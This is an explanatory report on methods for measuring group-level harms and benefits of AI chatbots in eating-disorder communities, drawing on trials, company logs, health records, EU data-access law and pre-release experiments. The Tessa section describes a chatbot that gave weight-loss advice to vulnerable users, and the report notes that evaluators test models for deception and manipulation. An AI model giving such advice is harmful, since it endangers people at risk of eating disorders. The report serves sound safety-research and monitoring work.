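More than half of the harm therefore falls on people who never used the chatbot. Researchers who compared users with non-users in the same community would find a difference of 0.1. They would miss half of the harm to users and all of the harm to non-users, because the comparison group was also harmed.

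That comparison could show no effect even when there is one. If non-users also scored 2.2, perhaps because everyone had taken up "the plan", the difference between users and non-users would be zero, but the overall effect would be 0.2.

Assigning access at random within groups matters because, if members had chosen whether to use the chatbot, those who were already unwell might have been more likely to use it, and that difference would be mixed up with the direct effect. To measure spillover, researchers also need groups in which nobody has access. They need many groups of each kind, since any two communities will differ even without the chatbot.

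The results apply only to the level of access the researchers tested. Raising access from 30% to 60% might double the spillover, or might barely change it if most members had already seen the posts. The definitions also fail when groups overlap. If a woman reposts the plan from a treated community in an untreated one, scores rise in both and the difference between them shrinks. Researchers can reduce this problem by counting communities that share many members as a single group.

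### Which people to study

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out in 1985 that a cause can be invisible when everyone is exposed to it. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers who compared individuals would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because smoking could not explain why one person fell ill and another didn't. Likewise, in a forum where every member has seen "the plan", comparing members would show who is most susceptible to it. To find out whether it made the whole group worse, researchers would have to compare the group with others, or look at the same people over time.

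Rose also showed why studying only the most vulnerable people can be misleading. In the figures he used, mothers under 30 had the lowest risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, but they accounted for 51% of cases because they had so many babies. Mothers aged 40 and over had a much higher risk but accounted for only 13% of cases.

The same could be true of a chatbot. Suppose that a million people use one, and that 1% of them are so vulnerable that it adds 1 in 100 to their risk of an eating disorder. For everyone else it adds 1 in 2,000. (These risks are invented.)

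- High-risk users: 10,000 × 1/100 = 100 extra cases
- Everyone else: 990,000 × 1/2,000 = 495 extra cases

A safeguard that identified every high-risk user and protected them completely would leave 495 of the 595 cases. Halving the risk for everyone else would prevent more than twice as many cases as eliminating it for the high-risk group. But each of these other users would gain very little, since the chatbot was never likely to make them ill. Rose called this the prevention paradox: a measure that does a lot of good across a population may offer little to each person in it.

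The conclusion depends on the numbers. If the added risk for ordinary users were below about 1 in 9,900, the high-risk group would account for most of the cases. Nobody knows whether the risk from any real chatbot is above or below that threshold. The high-risk group may also be much larger than 1%. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* cites a study in which about 23% of college-age women were concerned enough about their weight and shape to be at risk.

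*Establishing a Theory-Based Multi-Level Approach for Primary Prevention of Mental Disorders* applies Rose's reasoning to young people's mental health and notes that Rose considered the two approaches compatible. A study could likewise combine them by recruiting a broad sample, adding extra people at high risk, and reporting results for each group as well as for everyone.

Changes that affect everyone also need testing for small harms. Rose described a cholesterol-lowering drug that, in a trial, seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about 1 in 1,000 people a year. A chatbot that became very guarded about food could slightly harm a great many people who need ordinary advice.

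### Counting benefits

Any study that counts only harm will make removing chatbots look better, even ones that help more people than they hurt. Researchers should choose an outcome that can improve or worsen, such as a symptom score, and record improvement as carefully as deterioration.

The best-known evidence of benefit comes from *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025). The trial tested Therabot, a chatbot trained on therapy dialogues prepared by experts, with 210 adults who had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For the first four weeks, the Therabot group received daily prompts to use the chatbot. For the next four, they could keep using it without prompts.

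Symptoms of all three conditions fell more with Therabot than on the waiting list at both four and eight weeks. Among the 89 participants at risk of an eating disorder, weight concerns improved more with Therabot, by 0.82 standard deviations at four weeks (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 1.37) and 0.63 at eight weeks (0.07 to 1.18). An effect of 0.82 is large by the usual rule of thumb, but the intervals are wide enough that the true effects could be small.

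Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports average reductions of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns related to eating disorders. These percentages make Therabot's effect look larger than it was, because people on the waiting list improved too. After eight weeks, depression scores fell by 7.93 points among Therabot users and by 4.22 among people on the waiting list, so more than half of the users' improvement would probably have happened without Therabot.

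The trial's participants also knew whether they were using the chatbot, which could have affected how they answered the questionnaires. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out that the eating-disorder group was at risk but not yet ill, so the result is more relevant to prevention than to treatment. The control group was on a waiting list, so the trial can't show that Therabot is better than another chatbot or an hour a week with a sympathetic person.

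Staff also reviewed Therabot's replies after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Together, these interventions came to about one per 1,000 user messages. The trial therefore supports a purpose-built chatbot under human supervision, but it provides little evidence about general chatbots used without supervision. The researchers themselves warn that such systems can be dangerous to someone in a crisis.

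The prevention trial with 700 women was larger and longer, and its effects were much smaller, at about 0.2 standard deviations on weight and shape concerns at both three and six months. It tested an early version of the Tessa chatbot. Testing that version did not protect users after the switch to a generative model, which is a good reason to name the exact version in the study question.

Choi and colleagues studied a different kind of benefit. They built RecoveryTeller, a chatbot based on GPT-4 that spoke as though it had recovered from an eating disorder, and compared it with WellnessBot, which gave similar guidance without the personal story. Twenty-six women with eating disorders, some of them self-diagnosed, used both chatbots in random order, each for ten days.

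Eighteen of the women felt a stronger bond with RecoveryTeller and two with WellnessBot. Sixteen found RecoveryTeller more emotionally supportive, compared with eight for WellnessBot. But 13 preferred WellnessBot overall and nine preferred RecoveryTeller, partly because some women mainly wanted information. For at least one woman, hearing that the chatbot had recovered made her own recovery feel further away.

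The women generally rated both chatbots as helpful, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show that either one improved their health. It does show that a chatbot can affect what people think is normal. The researchers had no vetted collection of real stories to draw on, and they had told the women that RecoveryTeller's experiences were simulated. Several women still believed the stories came from real people who had recovered, and some felt less alone as a result. In the same way, a chatbot that claimed to have followed an unhealthy practice could make that practice seem common.

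None of these trials measured outcomes among the participants' friends or fellow group members, so they estimate only the benefits to users. If a woman who feels better starts encouraging others to see a doctor, the trials would not detect that either.

Benefits and harms can also offset each other in an average. Suppose that 900 users improve by 0.2 points on a symptom scale and 100 get worse by 1 point. The average improves by 0.08 points, although one user in ten is substantially worse off. Li and colleagues warn about this, but they also warn that searching through subgroups can produce unreliable findings. Researchers should therefore decide before the study which groups they will examine, such as people with a previous eating disorder, and recruit enough of them to get a useful answer.

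## Monitoring after release: company logs, online communities and health records

Once a model is in public use, the developer's conversation logs, posts in online communities, and health records can help show whether it is harming a group. Each covers a different stage between the model's reply and its effect on someone's health.

| Source | Links of the chain it covers | Who holds it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
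| Company logs | Generation | The developer, or the business that runs the chatbot | Minutes to hours |
| Online communities | Resharing, amplification and some of normalization | Platforms, and partly anyone who can read the group | Hours to days |
| Health records | Behaviour, once someone gets care | Clinics, hospitals, insurers and national registers | Months to years |

In the invented diet case, the evidence is split among records that don't refer to one another. The developer has the woman's request and the reply, the forum has "the plan" and everything members wrote about it, and a clinic may one day have a diagnosis for the sixteen-year-old.

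### Company logs

Logs contain what people really asked, so a developer can use them to estimate how often its model fails in ordinary use, which tests with hand-picked prompts can't do. Logs also include the time and the model version, so a developer can spot a change within a day of an update. But they only record what happens inside the app. A developer can count how often people press "copy", but can't see where they paste the text. Someone who posts it in an online group looks the same in the logs as someone who saves it in a private note.

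OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) uses this kind of data to estimate how many ChatGPT users show signs of three problems in a given week.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

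ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that the user percentages represented about 560,000 people in the first row and 1.2 million in each of the others. Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them twice. The suicide figure for messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, while the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent.

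These figures don't include eating disorders. OpenAI has also developed "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time, but it limits them to self-harm and harm to others. The company tests its models on eating-disorder prompts, but without a count of the people who write to ChatGPT about the subject, outsiders can't tell whether a 1% failure rate affects a hundred people a week or a hundred thousand.

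Anthropic's Clio system, described in December 2024, lets the company study logs without having staff read them. Clio uses a model to summarise each conversation without identifying details, then groups similar summaries, gives each group a title, and discards groups that are too small. Anthropic used it for *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), which found that 2.9% of conversations were emotional, such as counselling or companionship. The headline results include no separate figure for eating disorders. Discarding small groups protects privacy, but it could hide a few dozen forum members all using the same harmful prompt.

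### Why most flags can be wrong

To count conversations about disordered eating, a developer needs a classifier, a program that labels each conversation as showing signs of it or not. The classifier's sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags. Its specificity is the share of other conversations it does not flag.

Suppose that 0.1% of conversations show signs of disordered eating, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In a million conversations, it would produce:

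- 1,000 real cases × 0.90 = 900 correct flags
- 999,000 other conversations × 0.01 = 9,990 false flags

About 8% of flags are correct (900 / (900 + 9,990)). The share is this low because harmless conversations outnumber real cases by 999 to 1, even though the classifier misclassifies few conversations. It flags 1.09% of all conversations, more than ten times the 0.1% that are real cases.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, where it compares its system to a test for a rare disease and accepts some false alarms in order to find enough real cases. It doesn't give its classifiers' error rates. A classifier with 99% specificity would flag about 1% of messages even if nobody had psychosis or mania. The estimate of 0.01% must therefore come from a far more specific classifier or from some correction.

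Trends are just as easy to misread. If real cases doubled to 0.2% of conversations, the share flagged would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18%. A software change that lowered specificity from 99% to 98.9% would raise the share from 1.09% to 1.19%, even if nothing had changed among users.

A random sample that people label by hand can correct the estimate, as long as it includes conversations the classifier didn't flag. Suppose clinicians read 500 of the 10,890 flagged conversations and find 41 real cases. They also read 10,000 of the 989,110 unflagged ones and find a single case. The estimated total is:

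10,890 × 41/500 + 989,110 × 1/10,000 = 893 + 99 = 992

That is 0.099% of the million conversations, close to the true 0.1%. If the clinicians instead read 10,500 conversations picked at random, without using the classifier, they would expect to find only ten or eleven cases, and the margin of error would be nearly twice as large.

The weak point of the estimate is the unflagged sample, because each case found there adds about 99 to the total. By chance, the clinicians could easily have found none or three. The estimate is also sensitive to labelling mistakes. If the clinicians wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 1,000 as a case, they would find about ten extra cases in the unflagged sample, and the estimate would double to about 2,000. A second reader should therefore check every case the first one finds.

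When clinicians judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Deciding whether a stranger's messages show signs of an eating disorder is a different task, but probably no easier. OpenAI also warns that its figures may not be comparable over time as its definitions and methods change. To follow a trend, a developer would have to relabel some old conversations under the new definitions.

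### Posts in online communities

Posts can show whether members copied a plan, how others responded, and whether newcomers took it up. Monitors could count the total number of posts and how many different members post AI output. They could record how many newcomers mention following a plan in their first month, and what share of replies to such posts object. If 30% of replies objected in January and 5% in June, the group may have come to accept the practice, or the members who objected may have left.

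Anyone who can join a group can read its posts, but usually only the company running the platform can see how many people viewed a post, what moderators deleted, and who reads without posting. The sixteen-year-old, for example, might follow "the plan" for months before she posts anything.

Researchers often can't tell from a post whether a model wrote it. Searching for chatbot names would miss members who don't say where a plan came from, and would pick up jokes and complaints about AI. Mentions could also rise just because people became less embarrassed about using chatbots. Fixed search terms can also miss posts because members change their spelling when platforms ban tags.

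Posts in online communities are poor evidence about health because a member may exaggerate her illness to fit in, or hide it from people who know which account is hers.

### Tessa

Public posts can reveal a fault that the organisation responsible for a chatbot has missed. This happened in 2023 with Tessa, the US National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot, after its technology provider added a generative model without the association's knowledge. Winecoff and Klyman note that Tessa had been running for more than a year and that early feedback was positive. According to *Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), the association announced in March 2023 that Tessa would replace a phone helpline that handled 70,000 calls a year.

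In May, the activist Sharon Maxwell, who had had an eating disorder, posted on Instagram about Tessa's weight-loss advice. The association took the chatbot down within days. Psychiatric Times writes that Tessa "had to be withdrawn almost immediately", which is true if counted from the complaints but not from the chatbot's release.

The association could have detected the change with little effort. Tessa was supposed to give only approved replies, so a program that compared each reply with the approved list would have flagged the first unapproved one, with almost no false alarms. Staff could also have sent Tessa the same 20 questions every day and checked whether the answers changed. Both checks require access to the live system, which an organisation can include in its contract with a provider.

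A general chatbot has no approved list, and its answers vary between attempts. A business that builds on one can still repeat a fixed set of questions, but it has to ask each question many times and look for a change in the overall pattern of answers.

Maxwell's posts exposed the problem but couldn't show how many people had received such advice or whether it had made anyone ill. The discovery also depended on a user who recognised the advice as harmful and was willing to say so in public. Many people with eating disorders hide their illness, and someone who wanted to lose weight might have been pleased with Tessa's advice. So although complaints are useful for detecting problems, a lack of them is weak evidence of safety.

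### Health records

Of the three sources, only health records normally contain professional diagnoses. But people often get treatment years after they become ill, if at all, so the developer might have replaced the model several times before a rise in diagnoses appeared.

Random variation can also hide a small effect. The Finnish cohort had 89 new eating-disorder diagnoses per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, a region with a million young people would average 890 a year. Chance alone would move the count between about 830 and 950 in 95% of years, so a 5% rise, or about 45 extra cases, would not stand out. Emergency visits and helpline calls are quicker to count than diagnoses, but a news story about chatbots could increase calls on its own.

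The larger problem is that health records rarely mention chatbots. Psychiatric Times urges clinicians to consider the influence of chatbots and social media first whenever an eating disorder begins or gets worse. If they asked every patient about chatbot use, the records would become more useful, but only with a comparison group. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, cites a survey in which 64% of American teenagers used chatbots. Even if chatbots had no effect on eating disorders, about 64% of teenage patients would say they had used one, so clinics would also have to ask similar teenagers without eating disorders.

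A question about personal use would still miss spillover. The sixteen-year-old has never used a chatbot, so she would truthfully answer no.

### Connecting the sources

Shared links are the simplest way to connect a conversation to a post. The developer knows which conversation each link leads to, which model version produced it, and how many people open the link. The platform knows where members posted the link and how many people saw the post. If both published weekly totals, researchers could see whether sharing rose after a model update.

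People may share most chatbot outputs without a link, because a screenshot is just as easy. Suppose researchers find 300 links on a forum, and members say in a survey that they use a link for one in every 20 outputs they post. Researchers would then estimate that the forum contains about 6,000 shared outputs. The multiplier of 20 would be wrong if an app made links harder to create after the survey, or if members who post screenshots were less willing to answer surveys.

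Researchers can also look for nearly identical text in logs and posts. One way is to cut each text into overlapping runs of five words and count how many runs the two have in common:

similarity = runs found in both texts / different runs found in either text

A 100-word meal plan has 96 runs of five consecutive words. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 91 of 101 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.90. Changing every fifth word alters all 96 runs and reduces the similarity to zero, although any reader would recognise the plan.

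Software that compares meanings would catch a forum post that rewords a chatbot's meal plan. But ordinary meal plans resemble each other, so it would also match many unrelated ones. Screenshots add another source of error because a program must first turn the image into text. Even an exact match doesn't show which text came first, since a worried member may have pasted a forum post into a chatbot to ask whether it was safe. Comparing the times of the conversation and the post would help, unless the post was a copy of an older one.

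Provenance marks identify text or images as AI-made. Some are labels stored in an image file, which a screenshot doesn't copy, and others are part of the content itself. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a method in which the model favours a secretly chosen part of its vocabulary that changes from word to word. If that part is half the vocabulary, an unmarked 200-word text will contain about 100 favoured words, and a text with 140 is almost certainly marked. Short posts are harder to classify. A marked 20-word post would have about 14 favoured words instead of 10, but unmarked posts of that length have 14 or more about 6% of the time. Paraphrasing also weakens the mark.

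A count of marked items also needs a total to compare it with. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically, but Scott and Jahangir (2026) point out in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that it was unclear whether these were all the AI-made videos on the platform. If the number of labels doubled, users might be posting twice as many AI-made videos, or TikTok might be finding a larger share of them. The label doesn't show whether a video relates to eating, either.

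Some people would agree to give researchers their chat histories and posts, a practice called data donation. These records can show what a person asked, what they posted and what they left out. In the diet case, they would show that the woman removed the advice to see a doctor. But donors are unlikely to be typical. If 20% of a group's members are ill and ill members are half as likely to donate as everyone else, only 11% of donors will be ill. People may also delete their most embarrassing conversations before donating.

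A repeated survey of a fixed panel can measure normalization and behaviour, which logs barely record. Researchers recruit group members and ask them the same questions every few months, including after they leave the group. The questions could cover symptoms, how common members think strict dieting is, and whether they have seen or followed AI-made plans. Researchers could also use the answers to help correct the other methods, for instance by estimating how many shared outputs are screenshots.

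Panels also have gaps, because the people who become most ill may stop answering and many members won't know whether a plan came from a chatbot. Researchers would have to keep adding new members. Frequent questions about food and weight might also upset some members or change how they eat, so researchers should ask only as often as necessary.

### Data access under EU law

Researchers outside the companies can do little of this monitoring without data. JCOTS found a lack of independent safety testing and incident reporting for commercial chatbots, and little evidence of causal effects across whole populations. It recommends laws requiring companies to disclose more.

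The European Union already has such a law for the largest online services, the Digital Services Act (DSA). It places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT and Reddit had joined this group (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) notes that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to be classified this way.

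The extra EU duties for ChatGPT and Roblox start in January 2027. Both services will have to assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. They must also give vetted researchers access to internal data and pay for yearly independent audits, although companies choose their own auditors (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*).

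It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web, but someone can discuss a meal plan with it for an hour without triggering a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, finds the classification defensible but expects its consequences to depend on how the Commission applies it.

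Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data. They can ask for anything already public on a service's interface. This is much more useful for studying Reddit than ChatGPT, where most conversations are private. For non-public data, they must apply to a national regulator and show that the research concerns systemic risks in the EU. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, tells researchers to check first whether public data would be enough.

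The rules on vetted access took effect on 29 October 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. At least one group has since gained access. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

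ChatGPT and Reddit will come under the same law at the same time, which could help researchers connect data from separate sources. In principle, a team could ask OpenAI for weekly counts of shared conversations about dieting, and Reddit for weekly counts of posts and views in the relevant groups. The team would have to deal with the Irish regulator for ChatGPT and the Dutch regulator for Reddit, and either regulator might refuse.

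Companies may also be slow to comply. Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* describes inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data in the first year of access to public data. The Commission has fined X for breaking the DSA, and in July 2026 it gave the company six months to carry out a plan on transparency and researcher access, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). The extra duties don't apply to small services, such as the eating-disorder forum that the Center for Countering Digital Hate examined, which had about 500,000 users, roughly 1% of the threshold.

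The risk assessments are public, but the companies write them. Google expanded its 2026 assessments to include risks from people using AI to think about suicide and self-harm, and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Scott and Jahangir caution that such documents don't address whether companies are actually keeping users safe.

### Outside assessors inside AI companies

Some AI companies have started to let outside assessors work inside them. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November, naming METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

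The announced work mostly concerns how models behave, not their effects on users' health. For example, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. But an assessor with a different brief could check a company's estimate of how many users show signs of an eating disorder. It could draw its own random sample of conversations and have clinicians label them on the company's premises, so that the data stayed there.

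Critics told NPR that OpenAI's programme offered much less than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised in September (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

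Access doesn't guarantee publication either. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. A count of users with signs of an eating disorder would be unlikely to help them do that, but a company might withhold it for other reasons, such as lawsuits.

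### The privacy of vulnerable users

The more closely researchers link these sources, the more they learn about people with an illness that many of them hide. A file that joined the sixteen-year-old's posts to her medical record could reveal her illness to her parents, her school or an insurer. Removing her name might not be enough to protect her, because, as Olaizola Rosenblat points out, a person may reveal their job, location and health concerns in a single chat.

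Even totals can reveal one person's health information. If a report says that 25 members of a small forum had a diagnosis in March, and another says that 24 of the same members had one before a particular girl's appointment, anyone who knows the date of her appointment can work out the result. Publishing only large or rounded totals reduces this risk but makes it harder to study small groups, where a harmful practice may start.

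People also share more than they mean to. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI removed an option that let search engines find shared ChatGPT conversations, after personal ones appeared in search results. Researchers who collect shared links could easily gather conversations meant for one friend. If they quote a post word for word, a reader may be able to find its author with a search engine.

For most monitoring, companies and platforms can each keep their own records and exchange only totals. Data donation and panels need individual records, so researchers should ask for consent, collect as little data as possible and delete it when the study ends. Consent is harder with teenagers, because asking parents for permission may reveal an illness that their child has been hiding.

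Companies may be tempted to use the same classifiers to contact users. With the error rates in the earlier example, a company that wrote to every flagged user about eating disorders would contact about 11 people by mistake for each one correctly identified. Some would find the message puzzling or intrusive. Members of a pro-eating-disorder community might decide that someone was watching them and move to a closed group that researchers and moderators could not see.

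## Testing group effects before release

Monitoring and experiments on deployed products can find harm only after a model has reached the public. Before release, a developer can still test some of the later links in the chain on a small scale by watching what people do with the model's replies.

A transmission chain tests whether a reply keeps its warnings as people pass it on. Parallel groups test whether the reply changes what a small community considers normal. A simulated community uses AI agents instead of people, which is cheaper and safer, but the results may not apply to real people.

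### Transmission chains

A transmission chain works like the children's game of telephone:

1. List every piece of advice and every warning or qualification in a model's reply.
2. Show the reply to one person and ask them to write it up for someone else.
3. Show only that new version to a second person, who writes their own, and so on.
4. Count how many items on the list remain at each step.
5. Repeat this with many separate chains, some of which start from a different reply.

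The main choice is what to ask participants to do with the text. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, compared retelling with sharing. In the first experiment, 1,080 people formed 360 chains of three and rewrote short stories from memory, as if telling a friend. In the second, 1,200 others said whether they would share the same stories online. Stories that contained a threat survived retelling better than neutral versions, but people were no more willing to share them. A team that wants to know what happens on a forum should therefore leave the text on the screen and let participants copy, cut or reword it.

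Chains also force everyone to pass something on. When Acerbi's participants were given a choice, they said they would share a story anonymously on 482 of 1,800 occasions and with friends on 322 of 1,800. A chain can show how a reply changes if it spreads, but researchers have to find out separately whether people would spread it.

Chains are cheap to run. Acerbi paid each participant £0.48 for about three minutes' work, or £518 for all 360 chains before fees. Most of the labour goes into coding the texts. Two people coded the same half of the texts and agreed on 94% of the items.

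Information quickly loses most of its detail as people pass it on in conversation. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) set up 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read articles on the benefits and harms of triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, and each person then discussed it with the next. In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the second person and three reached the last, all distorted. People also added seven claims of their own, two of which reached the end.

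Statements about harm outlasted statements about benefits, so the conversations became more negative. This suggests that warnings don't always disappear first. An alarming claim about a chemical may be easier to remember than routine advice to see a doctor, so a team has to test the particular warnings its model gives.

Repeating the original information may not undo the change. *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) ran 14 chains about nuclear energy or food additives and split each chain in two at the sixth person. In one branch, that person also read the balanced articles from the start of the chain. These readers distorted 20% of the statements, compared with 61% in the other branch, but their messages were not significantly less negative. With only seven chains per topic, the study could have missed a moderate improvement. Still, a forum moderator who pinned the full version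 of "the plan" might correct the details without changing the tone.

Language models can also form chains. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news article and asked it to share the important parts with the next agent. They repeated this for 100 steps in each of 100 runs. Of the 26 details they tracked, an average of 8.8 survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Hedges were among the first things lost. But the article had only two, and the text shrank to about 50 words, so this is weak evidence that models drop hedges in particular.

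In a second, more informative experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text on artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly certain. The model made the cautious versions bolder and toned down the overconfident ones. Their scores on a 0-to-10 assertiveness scale started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4.

People then read either the originals or the versions from the end of the chains. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the final version of a cautious text more credible than the original (4.42 versus 3.78) and were more willing to share it (4.20 versus 3.19). They were no more willing to use sweeteners, so people can become more willing to share a text without finding it more persuasive. An overconfident text also gained credibility, although the model had made it less assertive, so the loss of caution can't fully explain the gains. A smoother style may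 also have helped.

Chains can also change which model looks safer. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran six models, all now old, through chains of 50 steps. When the models had to write something inspired by the previous text, Mistral-7B produced less toxic (rude or disrespectful) language than Llama3-8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B was much less toxic. A developer who had compared only first replies would have chosen the wrong model for this use. Toxicity generally fell quickly towards zero, so repeated rewriting can also make a text less toxic.

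These results apply directly when forum members use chatbots to shorten or reword each other's posts. A realistic chain might alternate between people and models, and existing software can run such chains. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) used the PsyNet platform to run chains in which a person did one of four jobs, such as planning or revising a story, and AI agents did the rest. Most conditions had about two dozen chains.

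The most common flaw in chain experiments is that the instructions determine the result. A model told to pass on "the important parts" will shorten the text, and people writing from memory will forget things. Comparing two replies under the same instructions reduces this problem because the task affects both.

### Parallel groups

In a chain, each person hears from one other person once. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) note in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* that critics find this unrealistic, since people usually learn repeatedly from several others. A chain can't reproduce a forum, for example, where a newcomer sees dozens of members at once.

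To study norms, researchers can set up several copies of a small online community. They assign volunteers to the copies at random and give every copy the same topic, rules and layout. A chatbot answers members' questions, giving its current replies in half the copies and safer replies in the rest. After a week or two, the researchers ask members what they think is normal in their group and compare the answers from the two sets of copies.

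Several copies are necessary because identical groups can have very different outcomes by chance. The best-known demonstration is Music Lab, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) describe in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On a website, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the song and band names. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often people in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads.

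Different songs won in different worlds. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no download counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Watts later described in The New York Times a song that ranked 26th among the independent listeners but came first in one world and 40th in another. Popular songs also took a larger share of downloads when people could see each other's choices. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity.

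Suppose a developer gave one community the current replies and another the safer replies, and the first became stricter. Music Lab shows that two communities given the same replies could have differed just as much, so each community counts as one observation of how a norm forms, however many members it has.

A test needs at least four communities per condition to give a clear result. Eight communities can be split evenly between two conditions in 70 ways, and two of these put the four strictest communities together. If the replies made no difference, the chance of the four strictest ending up together would be 2/70, or about 3%. With three communities per condition, the equivalent chance would be 2/20, or 10%, so even a perfect separation could easily be luck.

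For outcomes measured on each member, a standard formula gives the number of independent people that the sample is worth:

effective sample = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the total number of people, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between groups. With 16 groups of 25, or 400 people, and a ρ of 0.2, the effective sample size is 400 / (1 + 24 × 0.2), or about 69. Doubling the size of each group raises it only to 74, but doubling the number of groups raises it to 138. If all members of each group gave the same answer, ρ would be 1 and the effective sample size would be 16, the number of groups.

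Chains have the same problem. When Jagiello and Hills compared nuclear energy with food additives, they treated 154 messages from only 14 chains as separate observations. Messages about nuclear energy were more negative (74% compared with 65%), but this difference is less certain than their test suggests.

Researchers can also replace members during the experiment to see whether newcomers take up a norm. Jacobs and Campbell did this in *The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition through Several Generations of a Laboratory Microculture* (1961). Participants in a dark room judged how far a stationary point of light seemed to move, while accomplices of the researchers gave exaggerated estimates. The researchers then replaced the accomplices one at a time with new participants, and the exaggeration lasted for four or five more replacements after the last accomplice left. A similar test could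 show whether a chatbot's suggestion persists after everyone who saw the original reply has left the group, as "the plan" did for the sixteen-year-old in the diet example.

Parallel groups cost more than chains. At £12 an hour, paying 400 people to each spend ten minutes a day in a group for a week would cost £5,600. The most common failures are too few groups and too many dropouts. In an experiment by Derex and colleagues, six of the 59 people who had to return for sessions on separate days did not finish. At that rate, a group of 25 would lose two or three members, and those who found its norms unpleasant might leave first.

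### Simulated communities

A simulated community has the same structure, but language-model agents play the members. Each agent gets a short description of a person, a memory of what it has done, and a list of possible actions, such as posting, replying or following another agent. Researchers introduce a chatbot's reply through one agent and let the simulation run. They can run hundreds of copies of the simulation from the same starting point and change only that reply, which is impossible with people.

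*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) examines Chirper.ai, a social platform on which every user is an agent. The researchers collected seven million English posts by 32,000 agents from April 2023 to May 2024 and measured how similar the agents' posts were.

Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow agents already similar to them (homophily). After they connected, their similarity rose about sixfold over a year. The increase also appeared among 4,805 agents with no written personality, so matching descriptions can't explain it.

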